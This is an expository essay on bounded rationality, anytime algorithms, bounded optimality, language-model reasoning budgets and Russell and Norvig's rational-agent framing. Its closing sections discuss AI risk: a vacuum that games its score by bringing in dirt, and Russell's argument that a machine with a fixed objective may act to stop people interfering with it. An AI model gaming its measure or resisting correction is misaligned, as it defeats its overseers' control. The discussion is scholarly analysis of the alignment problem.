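Exact calculation in a large Bayesian network can take more time than is available for the decision. A program that works through every possibility may then do worse than one that follows a rule of thumb and acts in time. Simon raised a similar problem with economic theory in 1955 and proposed replacing maximization with satisficing. Researchers who wanted to keep decision theory treated thinking as an action that takes time, and asked how much of it was worth doing.

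The statistician I. J. Good stated the idea in general terms in 1971. As Russell and Subramanian recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), he distinguished two types of rationality. A type I agent maximizes expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In Stigler's theory of search, a buyer incurs costs to obtain new information. Deliberation costs arise even when no information is missing, as when a chess player who can see the whole position has to work out what follows from it.

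Good sketched a way for a chess program to decide which positions to examine further. Russell and Subramanian call his method nearly practical but far from optimal. Simon wrote in 1976 that the global problem is to find the best decision "net of computational costs". He and Good therefore agreed on how an ideal chooser would treat these costs, but they left open how a real one could do the same.

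### Answers that improve with time

Eric Horvitz, one of Pathfinder's designers, noticed that research on algorithms usually treated a computation as useful if it finished and worthless if it did not. Simon's simplest model had likewise given each option one of two payoffs. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) wanted methods whose unfinished answers had some value, so that a program with less time would give a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Researchers came to call such methods flexible.

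Horvitz's example is a patient in intensive care who is struggling to breathe. Whether to give a costly treatment depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. One method estimates this probability by random sampling from a network and becomes more precise with time. Another leaves out the network's less important links, so it gives a rough answer sooner but improves slowly. Horvitz multiplied the value of each answer by a factor that shrinks with delay.

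He drew curves without numerical values, but invented numbers that follow curves of the same shape can illustrate the calculation. Suppose each minute of delay removes 5% of an answer's remaining value while the patient is stable, and 30% when the patient's oxygen is falling.

| Minutes | Answer from sampling | Answer from simplified network | Stable: sampling | Stable: simplified | Falling oxygen: sampling | Falling oxygen: simplified |
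|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 19.0 | 47.5 | 14.0 | **35.0** |
| 2 | 45 | 60 | 40.6 | 54.2 | 22.1 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 65 | 65 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 4 | 78 | 68 | 63.5 | 55.4 | 18.7 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 85 | 70 | **65.8** | 54.2 | 14.3 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 88 | 71 | 64.7 | 52.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 |

For a stable patient, the program should sample for five minutes. A sixth minute would improve the answer from 85 to 88, but the harm from the delay would outweigh that gain. When the patient's oxygen is falling, the program should use the simplified network and act after one minute. Horvitz wrote that limited time could "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics", and for the most urgent cases he added a third option, a stored default rule that is available almost at once but does not improve with more time.

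Choosing among the methods also takes time. Horvitz admitted in a footnote that designers would have to limit this higher-level reasoning by experiment or rule of thumb, because otherwise a program could reason endlessly about how to reason. Simon's house seller faced the same regress, because she had to know what learning was worth before doing it.

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term anytime algorithm for a method that returns an answer whenever it is interrupted, with the answer improving predictably over time. Such an algorithm can also stop and resume with almost no overhead. A chess program that searches one move deeper on each pass is an example. An algorithm's performance profile gives the expected quality of its answer for each amount of time spent.

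Dean and Boddy imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object after it appears and before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, so with several objects in view it must divide its time among them.

Suppose that object A reaches the end in two seconds and object B in five. Successive seconds of analysis add 30, 20 and 10 to the expected value of the robot's response to A, and 40, 15, 12, 5 and 2 to that of its response to B. If the robot always works on the object with the larger immediate gain, it spends the first second on B, the next on A and the last three on B, for a total of 102. Dean and Boddy's algorithm starts from the last deadline and works backwards. In the final three seconds only B is left, and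 three seconds on B add 67. A fourth would add only 5, so A gets both of the first two seconds, which add 50, for a total of 117.

The algorithm is optimal, up to the size of the time slices, when each additional second spent on an object adds no more value than the one before. It doesn't cover analyses that yield nothing until they are complete. Dean and Boddy also ignored the time the robot needs to work out the schedule because they considered it negligible when there are few objects.

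### Think longer or act now

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to single steps of computation in work published between 1989 and 1991. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the time it takes. Suppose that a program must choose between two acts. It estimates that A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, but it is unsure about B. Five more seconds of analysis would show B to be worth either 15, with probability 0.3, or 5, with probability 0.7. If the program acts now, it takes A and expects 10. If it thinks first, it switches to B in the good case and otherwise keeps A:

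0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5

The analysis takes five seconds and raises the value of the decision by 1.5 on average. If each second of delay lowers that value by 0.2, the total loss is 1, and the program should run the analysis. If each second lowers it by 0.4, the loss is 2, and the program should take A at once.

As with Pathfinder's questions, an analysis that cannot change the choice has no value. But a pathologist's answer adds a new fact, while a computation only works out what the program's existing data imply. Those data already determine the true value of B, so the 0.3 is the program's forecast of its own result, and it needs experience with similar computations to make that forecast.

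Russell and Wefald had the program prepare much of this in advance, so that it could estimate the effect of each step with little computation while it ran. A rule that considers one computation at a time can miss combinations, as can Pathfinder's rule of considering one question at a time. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on language models, notes that a computation's value also depends on the later computations it makes possible. Russell later conceded, in work with Subramanian, that there was no reason to think such approximations were optimal in any sense.

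### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian proposed a different goal for AI, and defined it by contrast with three others:

- Perfect rationality: at every instant, the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived so far.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually returns the act that was best when it began to deliberate.
- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent carries out the best combination of computations and act. This is their reading of Good's type II.
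- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the program that does best on its machine in the environments it will face.

They thought that AI theory had mostly pursued calculative rationality. Researchers proved that a program would eventually reach the right answer, whether by logic or by evaluating an influence diagram, and then looked for ways to speed it up. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

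A defender of perfect rationality can reply, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does, that the theory is a standard for evaluating acts and doesn't require anyone to calculate. Russell and Subramanian's definition of perfect rationality also concerns only acts. They object that no program on a real machine can produce the best act at the right moment, except in trivial environments. A designer therefore can't use the standard to tell when she has built the best program she could.

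Metalevel rationality has the same problem, because choosing which computations to do also takes computation. To deliberate ideally about a chess move within a time limit, a program would examine only the lines that reveal the best move, but a program that knew in advance which lines those were would already have solved the problem.

### The best program for a machine

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, an agent function assigns an act to every possible history of perceptions. Doing nothing counts as an act, so the function also records delays. A program l on a machine M produces one such function. The program's value is the average utility of what happens when it runs, weighted by the probability p(E) of each environment E in the set **E**:

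V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(history of E when l runs on M)

The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value among all the programs that M can run, a set written L_M:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), for l in L_M

Perfect rationality maximizes the same quantity over all agent functions, including those that no program on M can produce.

Suppose a computer with 8 megabytes of memory plays tournament chess. Its memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play chess, but the number is finite, so at least one has the best expected score against a given population of opponents. A machine can therefore always meet the standard of bounded optimality, even if nobody knows which program achieves it.

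The definition also stops the regress. The time a program spends deciding how to think is part of its running time, and lowers its score like any other delay. A program is bounded optimal if it does at least as well overall as every other program on the same machine, so nobody has to show that it chose its computations optimally.

The utility function U is part of the designer's statement of the problem, which is to choose the program that maximizes utility. The program itself may do no maximizing. Some programs may store and compare utilities, as Pathfinder did, but Russell and Subramanian say that this "is by no means required". A list of stored reactions with no probabilities could be bounded-optimal on a small enough machine.

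### A mail sorter

To show that bounded-optimal programs exist, Russell and Subramanian described a machine that sorts letters into bins by postcode. It scores 1 for the correct bin, 0 for a wrong one, and something in between for a reject bin. Its program runs a sequence of neural networks chosen from a set in which the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current one using the answer of the most accurate network that has finished.

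The best program depends on how delay affects the value of an answer. If the next letter's arrival time is known, the machine should run only the most accurate network that finishes in time. If each second of delay lowers the value by a fixed amount c, it should run the single network with the highest accuracy minus c times its running time, the same trade-off as in the choice between A and B. If the arrival time is uncertain, running a sequence of networks can be better than running any single one.

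Suppose that a quick network takes 2 seconds and reads 60% of letters correctly, and a slow one takes 4 seconds and reads 90%. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and having no answer is worth nothing. The slow network alone finishes in time with probability 0.6, so it is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The quick one alone is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the machine runs the quick one and then the slow one, the letter arrives between seconds 2 and 6 with probability 0.4, and after that with probability 0.4:

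0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60

Russell and Subramanian gave an algorithm that finds the best sequence, and tested it in a simulation with 40 networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 93% after three. The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better with no extra hardware. Its lead grew as arrival times varied more, because a short network early in the sequence leaves an answer ready if the next letter comes soon.

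The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve, since they did not run a real sorter. Their proof also covers only sequences made from a given set of networks, so another kind of reader might do better. The proof does allow for learned networks. If these are at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the best ones, and the estimates of their accuracy are off by at most half a point, the resulting program loses at most 2 points.

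Because exact bounded optimality may be too hard to prove for more complicated agents, Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on hard enough problems, it does at least as well as any other program when its machine is faster by some constant factor. They built one program that meets this standard for every deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it matches a program designed for the actual deadline. If that deadline is 5 seconds, the first four programs need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine, and the faster machine finishes them in under 4 seconds.

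When there is a penalty for delay but no deadline, this program needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian set an "aspiration level", the quality that the best program for that penalty would reach, and the program stops at the first answer that meets it.

### The charge against Simon

Russell and Subramanian credited Simon with raising the problem, but argued that satisficing was mainly useful for describing people and organizations and had led to "no general prescriptive framework for bounded rationality". They added that he could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but that the agent's design never varied.

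The house seller fits this description. In his appendix, Simon finds the seller's best acceptance price but doesn't ask whether another procedure would serve the seller better. His later model with Kadane goes a little further, because it also determines the order of the search. The charge holds on this point, because neither the appendix nor the later model provides a general way to compare procedures, and satisficing doesn't either. A seller whose acceptance price is too low satisfices just as much as one whose price is the best possible.

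"Descriptive" is a less fair summary of Simon's work. His factory rules advised firms on how much to produce, and in 1976 he described an optimization problem that included the cost of computing. Russell and Subramanian acknowledged in a footnote that he and Good might have meant finding a design that keeps the cost of deliberation low in general, which is close to their own proposal.

Simon's side can also reasonably reply that whoever looks for the best program has limited time and computing power too. The two authors joked that they were "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer. A chess programmer writes a program, tests it, improves it and stops when it plays well enough, so she satisfices in choosing a program. If she tried to count the cost of her own search, she would need the best method of designing programs, and the regress would return because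 finding that method also takes time and computation.

Russell and Subramanian could calculate the optimum for the mail sorter because they had simplified the problem, as Simon had done for the factory, and reduced the choice to sequences of forty networks. The definition also requires a probability for every environment, but in the situations where Artinger and colleagues think satisficing does best, nobody can list the possible outcomes. Russell and Subramanian themselves thought that strict bounded optimality would be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs, and they expected that finding good programs would depend largely on learning.

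Bounded optimality gave decision theorists a way to judge a heuristic without comparing it to an ideal that no machine can reach. Even the best program may skip most of the possibilities. Simon's approach describes how people and organizations arrive at workable procedures when nobody can compute the best one. The universal program lends his approach some support because it stops at the first good enough answer. However, its aspiration level comes from an optimum that someone has already calculated, whereas Simon's chooser adjusts hers by experience. The two accounts are compatible if we treat bounded optimality as a standard for judging programs, but they conflict if we treat it as a description of the programs that designers actually produce.

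### How long a language model should reason

Designers of language models now face the same choice between thinking and answering. A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers, and every token (a word or piece of a word) costs time and money. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces current work on this problem back to anytime algorithms, metareasoning and bounded optimality.

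In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to control the reasoning of a larger one. After each paragraph of reasoning, the controller either lets the larger model continue or instructs it to be brief, skip ahead, or stop and answer. During training, a correct answer earned a reward, with a bonus if it was shorter than other correct answers to the same problem, and a wrong answer earned a fixed penalty. With a reasoning model of 7 billion parameters, the controller raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks by 4.7 percentage points and cut output length by 53.3%.

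The evidence that the controller shortens reasoning is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. On AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner's improvement from 50.0% to 56.7% means two more correct answers. When Wen and colleagues applied the same controller to a 32-billion-parameter reasoner that had not been used in its training, average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 62.3% to 62.1%, while the reasoning became 45.6% shorter.

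Training adjusted the controller until its choices earned more reward, but the controller doesn't calculate the value of each further paragraph. This approach is closer to searching for a good program than to Russell and Wefald's explicit estimates. The reward counts the reasoner's tokens but not the controller's own computation. It also penalizes a wrong answer equally at any length, so the controller has no direct incentive to give up early on a problem that the reasoner can't solve.

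Giving up on a problem matters when several problems share a budget, as they did for Dean and Boddy's robot. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each question showed its point value, and one token budget covered the whole exam. A sensible strategy is to rank the questions by points per token needed, much as Simon and Kadane's digger ranks sites by probability divided by cost.

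The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. A question's place in the exam had a correlation of 0.68 with the order in which they worked on it, while its points had a correlation of between 0.00 and 0.11 with the tokens they used on it. To estimate the value of each question, Fan and colleagues had each model solve it separately with a budget of up to 40,960 tokens, then divided the points by the tokens used. In the ten-question exams with random point values, 59% of the questions that the models worked on were among the best by this measure, the same share that random choice would give. The models used about a third of their tokens on questions that they had failed even with the large budget.

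Asking the models to plan their budget made them attempt more questions but did not make them favour the valuable ones. In the 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower, by an average of 5 percentage points, than when each question had its own equal share of the budget. Fan and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger models may divide their budget better. The token counts for each question are approximate, because the researchers inferred which question a model was working on from question labels in the text.

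## Russell and Norvig's textbook

Stuart Russell published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig in 1995, the same year as his paper with Subramanian on bounded optimality. The book introduces the whole of AI, including search, logic, planning, probability, learning, language, vision and robotics, and connects these topics through the idea of an agent, meaning anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. In the second edition (2003), Russell and Norvig call their subtitle, "A Modern Approach", a "rather empty phrase". They explain that they tried to fit what the field knew into a common framework instead of presenting each subfield in its own historical context. This made some subfields harder to recognize, including heuristic problem solving, and they apologize to the people whose subfields were affected.

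### Four ways to define AI

They begin by sorting definitions of AI along two lines. Some definitions concern thinking, and others behaviour. Some measure success by likeness to people, and others by an ideal that they call rationality, under which a system does the right thing given what it knows. This gives four approaches:

| | Like people | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Cognitive modelling: programs that reason by the same steps as people | "Laws of thought": programs that draw correct conclusions by logic |
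| Acting | The Turing test: programs whose answers a questioner cannot tell from a person's | Rational agents: programs that act for the best expected outcome |

Russell and Norvig favour the rational-agent approach for two reasons. First, it is more general than an approach based on correct reasoning, which is only one way of acting well. Someone who touches a hot stove does better to pull her hand away by reflex than to deduce that she should, and sometimes an agent must act even though no action is provably right. Second, rationality has a clear definition that applies everywhere, whereas human behaviour suits one particular environment and comes from an evolutionary process that is still far from perfection. They see little point in imitating people for its own sake, and note that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

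The first reason is convincing, but the second is only partly right, because the standard of rationality isn't clear until someone has decided what counts as doing well.

Russell and Norvig use the General Problem Solver as their example of thinking like people, since Newell and Simon cared less about correct answers than about whether the program's steps matched those of human subjects. Russell and Norvig leave this approach to cognitive science because it needs experiments on people or animals, and they assume that their readers have only a computer. They also complain that early authors often confused the claim that an algorithm does a task well with the claim that it is a good model of how people do it.

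The textbook returns to GPS in its short history of philosophy. Aristotle had observed that a doctor takes the goal of healing as given and looks for a means to it, then for a means to that means, until he reaches something he can do now. Russell and Norvig credit Newell and Simon with implementing this procedure in GPS some 2,300 years later, and say that AI researchers would now call it a regression planner, one that works backwards from the goal. The label fits loosely, because in the logic example GPS rewrote the given expression step by step towards the goal and worked backwards only when a rule's conditions were not met.

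Russell and Norvig criticize the procedure because, as the hungry monkey example illustrated, goals alone cannot rank actions that would all work or might all fail. For those cases they turn to weighing outcomes by probability, an idea they trace to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld. They therefore treat GPS both as a theory of human thought, which they set aside, and as an incomplete theory of rational action.

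### The definition of a rational agent

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the first edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995), starts from the performance measure, the standard for judging how well an agent does. Russell and Norvig want an outside observer to set it, because some agents could not report on their own success and others would deceive themselves, like people who decide they never wanted what they failed to get. For a vacuuming agent, the measure might be the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, perhaps with deductions for noise and electricity use.

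Russell and Norvig warn in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for". If a cleaning agent is scored by the weight of dirt it picks up, a clever one will carry in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. The owner wants a clean floor, but cleanliness is harder to measure than weight.

Russell and Norvig call everything an agent has perceived so far its percept sequence. They define an ideal rational agent as one that, for each possible percept sequence, takes whichever available action it can expect to do best on the performance measure, given that sequence and its built-in knowledge.

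The word "expect" separates rationality from omniscience. A man crosses an empty street to greet a friend, and a cargo door falls from a passing airliner and kills him. He acted rationally, since he had no way to foresee the door. But someone who steps into a busy road without looking acts irrationally, even though she perceived no truck. Given what she knew, the risk was too great, and looking first would have raised her expected performance. Pathfinder's questions to the pathologist were justified in the same way.

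The four things that determine what is rational do not include computing time. Taken literally, the definition describes perfect rationality, which Russell and Subramanian rejected as a goal for AI in the same year. In the second edition, Russell and Norvig admit that perfect rationality demands too much computation in complicated environments. They keep it as "a good starting point for analysis" and refer readers to two later chapters on what to do when time is short.

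Simon had made the same point about computation in 1955, but Russell and Norvig do not mention him when they make it. He appears a few pages later, in a history of economics, as the pioneering AI researcher who won a Nobel prize for showing that satisficing models "gave a better description of actual human behavior". They thus treat satisficing as a finding about people and keep optimization as the standard for machines. Russell and Subramanian read Simon in the same way. Russell and Norvig come close to his argument when they write that AI and economics developed separately for many years partly because rational decisions seemed so complex to make.

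Russell and Norvig also keep the performance measure outside the agent. They leave it out of their outline of an agent program because a program can often score well without explicit knowledge of the measure. Their example is a calculator's square-root function, which the designer wants to be accurate to about 15 decimal places. A few lines of code that improve a first guess by Newton's method give the same answers as a stored table.

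The example fits their point less well than they suggest. The loop repeats until the square of the guess is close enough to the input, so the program does contain the designer's measure, as a threshold. It accepts the first answer that is good enough, as Simon's house seller does.

### One taxi and four kinds of program

Russell and Norvig compare agent designs using the example of an automated taxi driver, which was "somewhat beyond the capabilities of existing technology" in 1995. It should reach the right place quickly, safely, legally, comfortably and at a profit, but these aims sometimes conflict.

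In principle, the designer could store the right action for every percept sequence in a table. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. One of the taxi's cameras delivers 50 megabytes a second, so there are 2 to the power 1.44 trillion possible hour-long videos. Russell and Norvig give an exponent eight times smaller because they count bytes as bits, but nobody could build that table either. The four designs they describe next are ways to get the table's behaviour from a program of reasonable size.

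A *simple reflex agent* applies rules to what it currently perceives. If the car in front is braking, the taxi brakes. The rule is fast, but it works only if the current image alone shows whether the car is braking. Some older cars had no central brake light, and their rear lights could look much the same whether they were braking or not.

An *agent that keeps track of the world* also has memory. It stores the previous image so it can check whether two red lights have just come on. It can remember a car it saw in the mirror a moment ago and use its knowledge of how traffic moves to estimate where that car is now.

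A *goal-based agent* knows where the passenger wants to go. The current traffic does not determine whether to turn left or right at a junction, so the taxi works out where each turn would lead and picks one that gets it to the destination. It can decide to brake in the same way, by predicting that the car in front will slow down and that only braking will avoid a collision. This takes more computation than a reflex but is much more flexible. When it starts to rain, the taxi updates its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and all the behaviour that depends on that knowledge changes. A reflex agent would need many of its rules rewritten.

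A *utility-based agent* also has a number for how desirable each outcome is. Suppose that the passenger's train leaves in 40 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes nine times in ten, and 60 minutes when there is a jam. The back road always takes 35. If the taxi's goal is to reach the station, either route will do. If its goal is to catch the train, it will take the back road, the only route certain to succeed. Now let each minute of travel cost 1 and let catching the train be worth v:

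Back road: v − 35

Motorway: 0.9 × (v − 20) + 0.1 × (−60) = 0.9v − 24

The two routes are equally good when v is 110. For a commuter who can easily take the next train, v might be 30, and the motorway is better, with 3 against −5 for the back road. For someone on the way to a job interview, v might be 500, and the back road is better, with 465 against 426 for the motorway. The taxi with the goal of catching the train takes the back road for both passengers.

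Russell and Norvig say that utilities help when goals conflict and when the agent can't be certain of achieving any of its goals. They add that a set of goals can sometimes produce the same decisions as a utility function, as it does here for every passenger whose v is above 110. Goals then have an advantage, because the agent can act as soon as it finds an action that meets them, without comparing alternatives.

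A large part of the book is about goals, even though the order of the four designs looks like a ranking. Russell and Norvig assign search and planning, which take up six chapters, to achieving goals. They point to only two chapters for actual utility-based programs, one on games and one on decision-making agents. The chapter on games is also one of the six, so the two groups overlap.

Their vocabulary was also still mixed in 1995. They summarized each agent by its percepts, actions, goals and environment (PAGE). Their "goals" included putting parts in the correct bins, which a robot either does or doesn't do, and maximizing the purity, yield and safety of a refinery, which is a matter of degree. Later editions replaced PAGE with PEAS (performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors).

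The taxi faces the hardest kind of environment in Russell and Norvig's classification. It can't perceive everything relevant or fully predict what will happen, its present choices affect its later ones, the world changes while it thinks, and speeds and positions vary continuously. They describe medical diagnosis in the same way. A proof in propositional logic is more like their example of chess without a clock, where everything is in view, each move has a known result and nothing changes while the player thinks. These differences help explain why a pass-or-fail test was enough for the Logic Theorist, while the designers of Pathfinder needed probabilities and utilities.

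### Objections from psychology and robotics

Researchers who want AI to model human thought can object that the rational-agent definition is little help in building anything, because it specifies which action an agent should take but not how a machine could find it. People are the one known example of general intelligence, and studying them has produced methods that work. For example, Newell and Simon took means-ends analysis largely from transcripts of students thinking aloud, and it became a standard technique in planning.

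The comparison with aircraft only partly answers this point. Engineers could ignore feathers once they understood lift. Whether AI researchers can ignore human psychology depends on whether features of the mind, such as its small short-term memory, are accidents of biology or sensible responses to limited resources. In the second case, a machine with limited resources may need something similar. Russell and Norvig accept part of the point and write that AI and cognitive science continue to help each other, especially in vision and language.

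Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to deliberation. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he argued that designers should build robots in layers, each connecting sensing directly to action. One layer avoids obstacles, another makes the robot wander, and a third makes it explore. Such a robot has no central model of the world and does not compare plans.

This objection does little to weaken the definition, which concerns only what an agent does. A robot without a model is rational if its reactions do as well as any could on the performance measure, given what it perceives and knows. Brooks's argument applies more to the sequence of designs, because Russell and Norvig think that simple reflex agents work only in a very narrow range of cases. They illustrate the danger of built-in assumptions with the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone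 takes the ball away on the way, the beetle continues and acts as if it were plugging the nest with the missing ball.

The beetle shows that fixed reactions fail when conditions change, though beetles have survived with them for a very long time. Under bounded optimality, the dispute over fixed reactions has no general answer, because the best program depends on the machine and its environment. The definition covers both designs, so a designer can no longer use it to decide which one to build.

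### How new the framing was

Russell and Norvig quote definitions of AI from eight textbooks, which provide a rough test of how original their own approach was. None of the six books published before 1995 defines the field in terms of agents. Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight (1991) define it as the study of how to get computers to do what people currently do better. Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott (1985) define it as the study of "mental faculties through the use of computational models". Patrick Winston (1992) comes closest, defining it as the study of the computations that make it possible "to perceive, reason, and act". That is nearly a list of an agent's parts, although Russell and Norvig classify the definition under rational thinking.

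In their 1995 first edition, Russell and Norvig listed two definitions of AI under acting rationally, one by Robert Schalkoff (1990) and one by George Luger and William Stubblefield (1993). Both refer to intelligent behaviour and do not mention agents. Russell and Norvig later replaced them with two definitions from 1998. David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel define their subject, which they call computational intelligence, as the design of intelligent agents. Nils Nilsson, one of the inventors of A*, writes of intelligent behaviour in artifacts.

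Nilsson organized his textbook *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1980) around logic and production systems, in which rules change a store of data under a control strategy. His later textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (1998), made intelligent agents the "central characters" and began with simple reactive agents before giving them more elaborate abilities, much the same order as in the taxi example. The later book is not independent evidence of a general shift, however, because Nilsson had reviewed Russell and Norvig's textbook for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1996.

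The ideas behind the textbook's rational agent were older than the book. In 1977 Feldman and Sproull had their planner maximize expected utility, in his 1980 address Newell described AI systems as agents with goals and knowledge, and through the 1980s the designers of Pathfinder argued for reuniting AI with decision theory. Russell and Norvig's contribution was to make the agent the subject of the whole field, treating theorem provers, diagnostic programs and robots all as ways of turning percepts into actions.

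### Adoption and later editions

By the time of the second edition, more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first. This is good evidence that students learned about the rational agent early, but weaker evidence that their teachers agreed with the idea. The second edition has 27 chapters, each meant to take about a week, and Russell and Norvig encouraged instructors to choose among them. A teacher who cared only about search and logic could use the book and spend little time on its definition of the field.

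In the preface to that edition, Russell and Norvig say that the opening part now acknowledges the historical contributions of control theory, game theory, economics and neuroscience. They trace the theory of utility through Léon Walras, Frank Ramsey, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, and credit operations research with the study of decisions whose payoffs come later. They also say that their view of AI roughly matches the branch of control theory that designs systems to maximize an objective function over time. These acknowledgements came eight years after the definition they help to explain, but the first edition already had one chapter on the mathematics of utility and another on that of sequences of decisions.

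The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) mentions early writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky and Omohundro. For the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig worked with nine contributing writers, among them Judea Pearl, and added a section on the risks and benefits of AI to the first chapter. According to its preface, about a quarter of the material was new, and 22% of the citations were to works published after 2010. The main theme and the definition of AI, as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, kept almost the same wording as in 2003.

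Russell and Norvig's account of the field's history changed. In 2003 they titled its last part "The emergence of intelligent agents (1995–present)", dating the emergence to the year of their first edition. In 2020 they wrote that the rational-agent approach had prevailed "throughout most of the field's history". In this later account, researchers in the early decades built rational agents on logic, which made definite plans to reach specific goals, and probability and learning came later.

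The two accounts agree only if a program that pursues a pass-or-fail goal counts as a rational agent. One can call such a program a maximizer, as with the Logic Theorist, but the label adds nothing. The later account also obscures that Newell and Simon intended GPS as a theory of human thought, though the fourth edition still says so a few pages earlier. The 2003 version better matches the history of the programs, in which expected utility came late and through a few groups.

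### The standard model and Russell's case against it

In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig called the approach the standard model, in which people supply an objective and the machine optimizes it. They found the same pattern in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics. They wrote that the standard model was probably not the right one in the long run, because it assumes people can give the machine a fully specified objective.

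The 2020 edition returns to the example of the taxi, since driving, unlike chess or route-finding, has no built-in objective. If a self-driving taxi's only objective is safety, it should never leave the garage, because every road carries some risk. It has to balance progress against risk, the annoyance of other drivers and the passenger's comfort. The first edition mentioned most of these trade-offs and relied on the utility function to settle them. By 2020 Russell and Norvig doubted that a designer could write that function down correctly. They called the task of making the machine's objective agree with people's real preferences the value alignment problem.

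Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes the case at more length. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, and says people are now building systems that may become more powerful than they are. If such a system has a fixed objective and the people who wrote it left something out, the system will pursue the objective at the expense of what they left out, and may act in advance to stop anyone from interfering. It doesn't need consciousness or goals of its own to do this. Russell compares the position to that of someone with three wishes from a genie, who always uses the last one to undo the other two. He thinks the standard model makes a loss of control "almost inevitable" once highly capable systems work in the real world.

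The vacuum cleaner that brings in its own dirt illustrates the argument on a small scale, and nobody would find it alarming. A route-finding program also optimizes a fixed objective for millions of drivers, but threatens no one because it can only display a route. The danger therefore depends on the system being competent and having a wide choice of actions, which is consistent with Russell's wording.

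A machine may not pursue the objective its designers used to train it. In 1995 Russell and Norvig put the performance measure outside the agent, as a way of judging it. A neural network trained on a reward may have learned habits that merely coincided with the reward during training. This weakens the prediction that the machine will pursue the stated objective above everything else, but it offers little reassurance, because the machine might instead pursue something nobody stated, and stating the objective better would not prevent that.

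Russell proposes that machines should be uncertain about their objective. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the machine aims to satisfy human preferences but does not know at first what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. He expects such machines to be more willing to defer to people. "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, analyses why, using a robot that can either act at once or let a person decide whether to stop it.

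The taxi can illustrate the reasoning. It is considering a short cut along a bumpy road. With probability 0.7 the passenger would be glad of it, which is worth 10, and with probability 0.3 she would hate it, which is worth −10. Staying on the main road is worth 0. The expected utility of simply taking the short cut is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

If the taxi asks first, it takes the short cut only when she agrees:

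0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Even if interrupting her lowers the value by 1, asking has an expected value of 6, compared with 4 for going ahead. A taxi that was certain of her approval would expect 10 from going ahead and 9 from asking, so it would go ahead. The taxi asks only because it is uncertain, which is another example of the value of information.

The same arithmetic shows where the proposal is weak. If there is a probability q that the passenger gives an answer she will regret, asking is worth 6 − 10q, which is below 4 when q is above 0.2. A machine that rates people as poor judges of their own interests would therefore stop consulting them. It would also stop once it had learned enough, since at a confidence of 0.95 going ahead is worth 9 and asking 8.5. That does no harm if the taxi has learned her preferences correctly, but if its designers left her true preferences out of the range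 it considers possible, it may become confident and wrong. Designers who no longer have to state the exact objective must therefore still state a range of possible objectives that includes the right one.

In Russell's alternative, the machine still maximizes expected utility but is uncertain what the utilities are. This is easiest to picture in a system that stores explicit probabilities, as Pathfinder did. Nobody yet knows where that uncertainty would go in a single large neural network. In 2022 Russell thought that over the next decade the field would likely swing away from neural networks trained end to end and back towards modular systems based on logic and probability.

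## Omohundro's argument that AI systems will become utility maximizers

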